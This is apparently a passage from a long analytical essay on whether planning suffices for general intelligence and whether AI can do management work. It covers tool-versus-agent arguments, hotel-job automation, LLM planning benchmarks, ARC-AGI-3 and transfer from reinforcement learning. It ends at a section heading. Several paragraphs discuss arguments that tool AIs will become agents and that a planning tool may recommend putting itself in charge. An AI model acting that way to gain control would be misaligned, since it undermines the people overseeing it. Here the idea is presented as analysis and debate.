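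Ngo suspected the opposite bias. He said people will tend to lump different human abilities together as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Ngo thought that being a chief executive takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and that a system might have some of these without the others. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It reasons well for that long, but after a month it has forgotten what it is doing because nobody trained it to remember.

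Yudkowsky replied that, as he recalled, researchers had trained a language model on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and found that it could handle passages of about 4,000. Given that tenfold increase, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. Their disagreement is partly about how far training carries over to longer and different work, which only experiments can settle.

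### The model behind the plan

The sufficiency claim has a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on how training works:

1. A planner takes a model of the world, a starting situation and a goal, and returns actions that reach the goal according to the model.
2. The planner can use only the facts and actions that the model contains.
3. Searching the model does not add anything to it.
4. Therefore a planner is no more general than its model.

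This is why the delivery firm's planner could do nothing about a leaking package. A richer model lets a planner handle more kinds of problems without any change to its search. If a restaurant's software has a model that covers only shifts, it looks for another cook when the fish cook calls in sick. If the model also covers the menu, the same software can take fish off the menu instead.

The model's accuracy also limits how far ahead it is useful to plan. If a model predicts the result of each action correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a 20-step plan goes as predicted with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy, the probability is about 82%. Searching faster with the less accurate model would not correct its errors. A planner that checks its progress and revises the plan will do better than these figures if its model covers whatever went wrong.

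A general model might come from learning to predict rather than from planning. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to predict could come to understand the world better than people do while being much less inclined to act in it. If so, most of the work of building general intelligence is training a system to predict, and a modest planner could use the resulting model.

But the premise that searching adds nothing to the model holds only for a planner that never interacts with the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that doing science includes searching for an experiment whose result will distinguish between two hypotheses. That search is planning, and it leads to a better model. A restaurant manager does the same when she offers a new dish for one week to find out whether anyone orders it. Planning can therefore help produce the general part of intelligence, as long as the system can also act,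 observe and learn. Planning combined with those abilities, rather than planning alone, might be sufficient for general intelligence.

The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec thought the hard part was perception and movement. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Brooks argued from evolution in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Life took billions of years to produce animals that could sense and move well, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with its surroundings, assuming that harder abilities take longer to evolve.

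Brooks's laboratory at MIT built robots on this principle. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the offices collecting empty drink cans. It ran simple behaviours side by side, with no central model of the building. For example, its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers. Herbert is a good counterexample to the narrow necessity claim, at least for simple goals, because it collected cans in a cluttered and changing place without working out a sequence of actions.

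The evolutionary argument is weaker. Ngo noted that some things that are trivial for engineers, such as wheels, are very hard for evolution, so how long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer. AI abilities also arrived in the opposite order to the one Brooks expected, since language models could discuss law and medicine before robots could reliably tidy a room. Still, his argument and Moravec's remain a useful warning about management, because much of what a good manager knows comes from walking around, and describing the job as "planning" leaves that out.

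### From advice to action

Even a narrow planner might become more than a planner if its owners keep giving it more control. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2012 that they don't have to. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool like this reports the best action it finds, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate finding the best action from carrying it out, so even a very capable AI could remain a tool.

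Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push the human out. He relies on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that if one step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If software takes nine minutes to prepare a purchase order and a manager then takes one minute to approve it, making the software instantaneous makes the process ten times faster. After that, the only way to go faster is to remove the manager. In high-frequency trading, where a person might account for half the delay, the limit would be a factor of two.

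People may also stop being useful for checking a program's work. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

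In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) answers the argument about speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. Fast reactions matter in guiding a missile or trading shares, so people will hand over control. Quality matters more in strategy, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to a person. Amdahl's law supports him, since removing a step saves only the time that step takes. If a board spends five of the roughly 520 working hours in a quarter on strategy, removing it would speed the company up by about 1%. Chess is a harder case for him, because it shows that human involvement may make the final choice worse as well as slower. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority anyway, since they would otherwise have to trust the AI to pursue their goals.

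Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from less, just as a medical trial that adjusts as results come in can reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed design. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. He acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. An office assistant that has to learn this by emailing real customers may never get that data.

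*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that laboratories are already trying to make their AIs act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense. But an AI can act autonomously without being general. A trading program, for example, may buy and sell all day without anyone's approval while processing only price data. Gwern gives good reasons to expect autonomous planning software, but only his argument about learning gives any reason to expect it to be general.

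*Tools want to become agents* gives a more direct argument that planning leads to agency. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that fits within their resources, those resources include the tool itself. Since the tool is clever and doesn't tire, the best plan will probably put it in charge. This works only if the tool is already good at many things. For example, a program that can only draw up nurse rosters would not be a good choice to run a hospital.

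### Many services or one agent

Drexler also proposes what he calls comprehensive AI services. Firms and governments already do work that no individual could do alone by dividing it among specialists. AI developers could similarly build many systems that each perform a bounded task, including coordinating other systems and developing new ones, so no single system would need to be a general agent.

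Drexler applies this to engineering design, which he treats as a typical planning task. One component discusses with the client what they want to build. Another turns the discussion into technical specifications. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores the results, and a library stores good solutions for reuse. Drexler thinks medical research would divide in a similar way, with different systems performing tasks that include managing projects and allocating money. Human engineering firms are organised in much the same way, and he argues that putting everything inside one general agent would only hide these tasks.

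Drexler says that a sufficiently broad and extensible set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence, so his argument does not imply that AI can do everything without generality. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his update after the arrival of large language models, he still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. He denies that it has to come as a single agent. This matters for the job claim because a firm could automate one particular management job with a handful of services, long before anyone had the complete set.

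The strongest reply is that building general ability may cost less than automating many tasks separately. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to many uses. In its hypothetical example, automating tasks separately costs $1 trillion each, while general ability costs $999 billion to build plus $1 billion for each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion and the general approach costs $1.009 trillion.

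On those figures, a developer who wants to automate many jobs should build a general model, even if none of the jobs requires one. A firm may then run its warehouse with a general model because that was the cheapest option. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that specialisation will return later in the process, because smaller models cost less to run. A translation model could lose most of its general ability, but the essay suggests that an AI chief executive would benefit from keeping all of it.

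### A manager's week

The main support for the job claim is the idea that a manager needs all of it. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an early 2025 essay that draws on a discussion among AI specialists and others, describes what an AI would need to turn $100,000 into a million-dollar profit. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had proposed this as a new test of machine intelligence. The AI would have to choose a good business idea, know when to abandon it, hire suitable people, avoid swindlers and remember everything that had happened since the company began. Planning a child's summer turned out to be similar, because camps have age limits, other families have holidays to work around, and relatives don't answer messages.

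People use judgement, memory, social understanding and learning on the job when they manage, but that doesn't show that the work requires all of these abilities. The argument that managing requires general intelligence because it draws on so many abilities is therefore too quick. The same essay opens with a joke by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. A mathematician replied in the comments that a person who proved it would also need judgement, memory and creativity, though an AI might get there by brute force. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Whatever abilities that took, it didn't require first building a machine that could do every job calling for judgement, memory and creativity.

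A better test is to take a job apart. Imagine Ruth, who manages a 40-room hotel with a small restaurant and works 40 hours a week:

| Task | Hours | Can someone specify it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up the staff rota | 3 | Yes: shifts, contracts and rest periods are constraints |
| Reorder linen, soap and food | 2 | Yes: reorder when stock falls below a set level |
| Set next month's room prices | 3 | Yes, given a forecast of demand |
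| Check invoices against orders | 3 | Yes: the figures match or they don't |
| Report occupancy and costs to the owners | 3 | Yes: the same figures every week |
| Answer complaints | 5 | Partly: a rule can cover a broken shower, but not a ruined honeymoon |
| Hire a receptionist | 4 | Partly: checks on experience and availability, but not on who will stay calm at midnight |
| Settle a quarrel between two cleaners | 3 | No: she has to find out what it is really about |
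| Walk around the building | 6 | No: she is looking for whatever is wrong |
| Decide whether to close the restaurant | 8 | No: the options and the goal are both in dispute |

Software could take over the first five tasks, which take 14 hours, without anything like general intelligence. Ruth would have 26 hours of work left and could manage about one and a half such hotels. If rules also handled half of the complaints and hiring, she would have 21.5 hours left and could manage nearly two. A firm that owned many hotels could save a lot of money this way without automating the hard parts of the job.

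The owners can also change the hotel. They can install self-service check-in instead of hiring a receptionist, and use a cleaning agency, which then has to deal with the quarrel. They can give a fixed refund to any guest who complains, have guests report faults by sending photographs, and close the restaurant. Someone at head office still makes occasional decisions about strategy, but for a hundred hotels at once. These changes eliminate Ruth's job even though nobody has built a machine that can do it. The job claim fails here because a firm wants the hotel to make money and doesn't care whether software does the work the way Ruth did. Algorithmic management has already removed parts of many managers' jobs in this way.

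The new hotel is worse in some respects. A regular guest whose mother has just died in the local hospital gets the same refund and automatic message as everyone else. Splitting the work among programs also makes it harder to coordinate. Most coordination is routine, since the pricing program can send its forecast to the rota program. But if a pipe burst on the morning of a wedding, Ruth would ring a rival hotel and ask for twelve rooms. In the new hotel, the burst pipe would affect the rooms, rota, prices and complaints all at once, and no program is set up to handle these as one problem.

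A system probably does need something close to general intelligence to do everything a good manager does, including in situations nobody foresaw. This holds whether the system is one agent or a large set of services. Running an ordinary business profitably in most weeks requires much less. A test of AI in management, such as the experiments with AI shopkeepers, is therefore better evidence about generality if it includes unexpected situations.

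### When the worker designs the job

Someone still had to decide that the hotel should work differently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made an argument in 2025 that explains why this matters. He uses AGI to mean a system that can do what ambitious adults do on their own, such as learning new skills, doing research, and founding and running companies. He said the language models of 2025 would "crash and burn" if asked to build up a company over years. But he thinks economists are wrong to treat AGI as one more case of labour automation, because it would find new things to do and organise the work itself, rather than just take over tasks in an economy that people have organised.

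Byrnes draws his conclusion from two principles of economics. The first is that the amount of work is not fixed, so when a population grows, the newcomers create new businesses and new demand, and labour does not become worthless. The second is that products get cheaper as producers make more of them. Human labour follows the first principle and manufactured goods follow the second, but AGI would follow both. More AGI would find more profitable things to do, which would pay for making still more of it at a lower cost, so the market would never settle at a stable price. Byrnes sees a slower precedent in humanity, which grew from a few thousand people to eight billion, with an $80 trillion economy.

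Several people disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a market can balance supply and demand at each moment while both keep growing, and that shortages of chips and electricity could slow the whole process. The same commenter said that as organisations grow, they need more meetings and more layers of supervision, which can make each further unit of output more expensive. Byrnes answered that this limits the size of a single firm, and that if the first company became bloated, others would start up and undercut it. He also thought that AGI would be much better than people at coordination, in which case managing would be one of the abilities that drove the growth.

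Another commenter said that the economists Byrnes quoted were mostly talking about narrow AI. Byrnes replied that this was his complaint, because their training had made general AI hard for them to imagine. The critic who had raised the problem of shortages thought the real disagreement was about which abilities AI will have. Neither economics nor a list of automated tasks helps much in answering that question. For example, software could take over 14 of Ruth's 40 hours, then 18.5, and eventually all of them, and still be unable to open a hotel.

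## How did general-purpose language models become able to plan?

The reverse influence, in which general models become able to do a job nobody built them for, is easiest to observe in planning. Since 2022, researchers have tested language models on the same kinds of puzzle and used a computer to check the answers. The early models could rarely put a few coloured blocks in the right order. By 2026 a general-purpose model was solving more problems than the winners of the latest international planning competition.

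### Blocks under other names

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built the best-known tests of planning in language models. *PlanBench* (2022) uses the kinds of domain that appear in planning competitions. In the simplest, Blocksworld, a hand has to rearrange blocks into a given stack, moving one at a time and never lifting a block that has another on top of it. Planning software generates the problems and checks the answers, so a plan that sounds sensible but doesn't work is marked wrong.

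In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave several OpenAI models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. Given one worked example, GPT-3 solved 6 of them and GPT-4 solved 206. GPT-4's average success rate across all the domains in the study was about 12%. Of 50 people given one Blocksworld problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

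Changing the words hurt performance far more. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast", while the rules stay the same. Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of renaming at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners were domain-independent, and it makes no difference to a classical planner. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the original words but only 1 with the new ones. It solved none when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the model was matching patterns in familiar language, since a system that reasoned from the rules would have handled the new names.

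Planning can be divided into knowing which actions exist and what each one does, and ordering those actions so that none of them spoils another. Language models had learned a great deal about actions from text, but they were bad at ordering them. Tasks such as listing what to do before a wedding had made them look like better planners than they were, because such lists need little careful ordering and their readers are forgiving. Training on planning puzzles helped only somewhat. After training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved 122 of 600. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova et al., 2024) also reported better results from training on optimal plans, but still described planning as difficult for the models of that year.

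Planning results improved sharply in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that wrote out long private working before it answered. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared it with ordinary models on the same 600 problems. The best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1, solved 62.6%, and all the ordinary models solved fewer than 5% of the disguised versions. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the old disguise had leaked into the training data, the researchers made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%.

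However, the model's success rate fell to 23.6% on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal, the model correctly labelled 27 of them impossible but wrote a full plan for 54. It also cost about $42 per hundred problems. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved each of the 600 problems in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer, in every disguise.

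### Level with the classical planners

A year later, language models still looked like poor planners. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine of them on 93 problems in five domains. The two best, o1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at length, each solved 63.4%, compared with 97.85% for the classical planner Fast Downward. Both solved every problem about stacking blocks and running a lift. But no model solved more than 4 of the 14 problems about a robot bartender, or more than 1 of the 19 about a robot tidying a house. Goebel and Zips judged the models too unreliable for robots.

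Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (November 2025), and they have since added newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains, 360 in all. These were much harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, compared with 5 in PlanBench, and some plans ran to more than a thousand steps. Each model received the formal description in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and the program VAL checked whether its plan worked. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

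GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 planning tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, while LAMA, a standard classical planner, solved 204. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The two competition-winning planners in the comparison, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, solved 227 and 234. When random strings replaced all the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152, but GPT-4.1 solved none.

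| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, some children having allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
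| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains where the same few actions repeat many times. It solved 89 problems there, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, it solved 156 and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each domain could have solved 253. A different choice of domains could easily have reversed the ranking, so the two systems are better described as level. Even so, language models had not been competitive with classical planners two years earlier.

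The two 2025 studies conflict less than they seem to. Goebel and Zips tested models released between June 2024 and February 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. The older generation also did badly on the newer test, where GPT-4.1 solved only 20 problems. But Corrêa and colleagues did not include the bartender or tidying-robot tasks, so their results don't show that newer models have overcome the failures on those tasks.

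Their test also left out things a user would care about. It accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage at it. Language models also sometimes return plans that break the rules of the problem, which classical planners don't do. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory, often finishing within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved only 157 of the problems, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. A firm that already has a correct PDDL description of its deliveries would have little reason to plan them with a language model.

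Even with every name scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain in its visible working. It recognised Sokoban, for instance, from the structure of a grid with things to push. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Scrambling the names lowered the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the model depended on remembering these puzzles, it should have lost more in the domains it failed to recognise. Memory may have helped in places, but it can't explain the overall result.

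### What changed in training

The leading explanation is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. A model such as DeepSeek's R1 writes out whole solutions and a program rewards the correct ones, so nobody has to show it how to reason. Over many rounds, the model learns to write out long reasoning in which it tracks intermediate results, tests them and goes back when something has gone wrong.

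These habits help with planning because slips compound over a long plan, as errors in a planner's world model do. With 99% accuracy per step and no corrections, a 200-step plan works only 13% of the time, but with 99.9% accuracy it works 82% of the time. A little more care at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability to plan. Compounding doesn't fully explain o1-preview's results, though. PlanBench's standard problems take 2 to 16 steps. If o1-preview had made errors at the same rate per step on longer problems, it would have solved well over half of them, but it solved only 23.6%. Either each step was harder in bigger problems, or the model ran out of space for its working. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of that working.

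Asking a model to write out its steps is not enough. When Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 record the state of the blocks before and after every move, it solved 214 of 600 problems, compared with 206 without this step. Training a model to reason seems to matter more, although the cleanest comparisons show fairly small gains. Goebel and Zips found that turning on extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 58.1% to 63.4% and Gemini 2 Flash's from 23.7% to 35.5%. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 is likely due to its training for problems that require reasoning, but they could not separate the effect of that training from the effects of other differences between the models.

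Longer reasoning may also improve only part of planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave smaller, openly available models 1,040 questions about planning problems, of eight types. They then looked for the simplest statistical account of which models got which questions right. A single planning ability fitted worse than two abilities that a model needs at the same time:

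p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the parts are 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly 18% of the time, and raising the 0.9 to 1 would increase that only to 20%.

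Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. In the delivery firm's case, operational reasoning covers questions such as whether a truck can load a package now and where everything will be afterwards. Structural enumeration covers whether the package could ever reach York and what has to happen in every plan that gets it there. Using larger models and letting them work longer improved operational reasoning a good deal but barely improved structural enumeration. Giving the models files for recording dead ends and places they had already visited didn't help either.

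This pattern would explain why o1-preview was so poor at recognising impossible problems. It may also help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 problems in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out, while the best planner solved 22. But the largest models that Huang and colleagues tested have 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, so frontier models may have overcome the limit.

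The cause of the improvement is uncertain because the companies publish little about training. Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess that o1 resembled AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning in place of moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training (the initial stage of predicting text), reinforcement learning and alignment research for its 2026 model, without saying how much each contributed. Outsiders also don't know whether the laboratories trained their models on planning puzzles, which would have been easy because software can generate unlimited puzzles and check the answers. If they did, the ability to plan was partly deliberate and owes something to the planning researchers who wrote the generators and checkers. If they didn't, it was a by-product of training for mathematics and programming. The four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognised are evidence that it was a by-product,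 but not proof, because a laboratory could also have trained its models on invented domains.

### Leaving the search to a planner

Kambhampati's group argued that language models could help with planning by supplying ideas for something more dependable to check or complete. In one of their 2023 experiments, they used VAL to find the errors in GPT-4's plans and had the model try again, up to 15 times. GPT-4 had failed all of the test problems on its own. With this feedback, it solved 41 of 50 in Blocksworld and 35 of 50 in logistics, after fewer than four rounds on average, but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) extended the method to o1, which was a better but still fallible source of plans. The system returns only plans that the checker has passed, whichever model proposes them.

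A faulty plan can also reduce the search a classical planner needs to do. LPG, a planner that repairs flaws in a draft plan, needed an average of 8.9 search steps on Blocksworld problems when it started from GPT-4's drafts, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. When the names in the problems were disguised, GPT-4's drafts were no better than an empty plan.

In another arrangement, the model translates a request in ordinary language into a planning problem in PDDL, which a classical planner then solves. Systems like SOCAP were laborious to move to a new field because people had to write such descriptions by hand, and language models translate well between formats. But the planner guarantees only that its plan is correct for the description it receives. If the model omits the rule that frozen food can't stay in a truck overnight, the planner could return a plan that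 fits the description but lets the food spoil.

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write programs instead of plans. For each domain, a model wrote several versions of a heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal to guide a planner's search, and of a policy, which looks at the current state and picks the next action. The researchers kept the versions that did best on ten small problems and ran them on large ones. If a policy picked an illegal action, their software substituted a random legal one, so any plan that reached the goal was valid. The combined system solved 630 of 900 competition problems, against 557 for LAMA. It used the language model once per domain instead of once per problem, so it needed far less computation than a model that plans everything itself. In several delivery problems, some of its plans were up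 to a hundred times as long as LAMA's because the policies kept taking steps and undoing them.

These results also suggest how a model may plan unaided. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the stacks from the bottom up, a method that always works and needs almost no search. Chen and colleagues' policies are fixed methods of this sort. They solved every problem in six of the ten domains, including Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport, but none in Sokoban or Floortile. Where a fixed method exists, a model needs only to find it and follow it for hundreds of steps without error. That is still an achievement, but it is a different one from searching through billions of states. Floortile fits this account less well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of its 45 problems, more than any of the classical planners. Perhaps it uses a method that the earlier models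 didn't find, or perhaps it does search, in words.

### Unfamiliar games

In all these experiments, someone told the model the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that leaves them out. The test comes from ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet co-founded, and follows his idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. The player faces a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

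In early tests on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, according to R&D World. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which plans very well from written rules, scored close to zero. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup partly measures memory, because it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% under this setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its earlier reasoning between turns and condense long conversations, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first. The Decoder's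 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software made for the test is off limits.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. With OpenAI's memory settings, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. It still scored 96.7% with those settings when testers set its reasoning effort to zero. Much of what it had lacked was therefore a way to retain what it had already worked out. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

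GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people do. But the games may have been less unfamiliar to the model than this result suggests. Developers had six months between the test's launch and the model's release to train it on similar games, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they did. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can expand training data to target a test directly.

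In a separate trial, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built its own planning software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. People had to write the world model for every classical planner, and MuZero needed millions of replays to learn one, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its model while playing and then wrote a search program to use it. The games are easier to model than most workplaces because their rules never change and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

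## Does training a model on planning or office work improve its other abilities?

General models probably learned to plan largely by practising other things, such as mathematics and programming. Training a model on planning or office work might also improve its performance in mathematics, science and unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers can test this by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how much it improves on others.

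### Building an office to practise in

A training environment for office work consists of a simulated company, tools for acting on it, tasks, and a scoring rule. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe one built by their employer, Surge AI. The company is a fictional online shop for computer parts. Its database holds more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties and promotions. An agent has 23 tools for actions such as searching for orders, processing returns and checking whether parts fit together. In one task, an order contains a case that won't fit the motherboard. The agent has to notice the conflict, recommend another case and work out the new total.

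Experts wrote the tasks and a checklist for each. One item might require the agent to point out that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A second language model compares the agent's final answer with the checklist, and the agent's reward is the share of items the answer satisfies.

The shop is deliberately imperfect. For example, its search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, it received ten orders, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

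During training, the model attempts each task 16 times, in a separate copy of the shop each time. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each piece of text partly at random. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a refund task has five items on its checklist and, in a smaller group of four, the attempts satisfy two, three, three and four of them. The rewards are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average is 0.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the best attempt slightly more probable and the text of the worst slightly less. The two average attempts have no effect. The program doesn't identify which step made the difference, but over thousands of attempts, habits that tend to raise the reward, such as searching again after getting exactly ten results, become more common.

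Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, in a single pass through 1,000 tasks. On 150 other tasks from the same shop, the share in which it satisfied every item rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

Expert checklists are expensive, and a model that marks answers can make mistakes. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, avoid both problems by starting from the solution. A program generates a mathematical problem, such as when to reorder stock, and solves it exactly. A language model then turns the problem into a workplace with its own records, tools and instructions, for between one and three cents. In one of these, the agent runs a hardware depot for six days. One truck brings at most six units a day, and each delivery costs 37.69 on top of the goods, however few it carries. The sales forecasts are unreliable, but the agent can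 look up the true demand for a product. Its score is

r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀)

where u is the agent's profit, u₀ is the profit from a simple policy that believes the forecasts, and u* is the best possible profit with perfect information. A result below 0 counts as 0. In the depot, u₀ is 22.74 and u* is 45.01, so an agent that makes a profit of 40 scores 0.78.

### Measuring what carries over

A transfer ratio puts a number on how much of an improvement carries over:

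transfer ratio = average gain on untrained tasks / average gain on trained tasks

A ratio of 1 means the model improved as much on other tasks as on the kind it practised. A ratio of 0 means it did not improve on other tasks, and a negative ratio means it got worse at them.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on maths problems alone and tested it before and after. Its average score rose by 26.2 points on four maths tests, 20.8 points on four tests of other reasoning (including science and programming), and 7.6 points on four tests that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). The transfer ratio, which is the gain on other tests divided by the gain on maths tests, was therefore about 0.8 for other reasoning and 0.29 for tests that need little reasoning.

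Most of the 0.8 ratio comes from ACPBench, a set of questions about planning, on which the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the average gain on other reasoning is 9.5 points and the ratio is 0.36.

Training on mathematics may not itself teach planning. Huan and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate solutions that a larger model had written without extended reasoning. This copy's maths average rose by only 4.6 points, yet it scored 69.3% on ACPBench. That small gain can hardly explain the jump in its planning score. The copy may simply have learned to give its answers in the format the test requires. Its transfer ratio for other reasoning is about 3, but the ratio is misleading when the gain on the trained tasks is small.

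Imitation also lowered scores on the tests that need little reasoning. This copy's average fell from 45.7 to 29.0, and the average of another copy, which imitated longer reasoning, fell to 21.1. The average of the model trained by reinforcement learning rose to 53.2, probably because reinforcement learning adjusts text the model already tends to produce, while imitation trains it to reproduce text that another model wrote. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference among more than 20 publicly available models. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried the improvement over to other subjects, and those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation.

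### Drilling a model on planning puzzles

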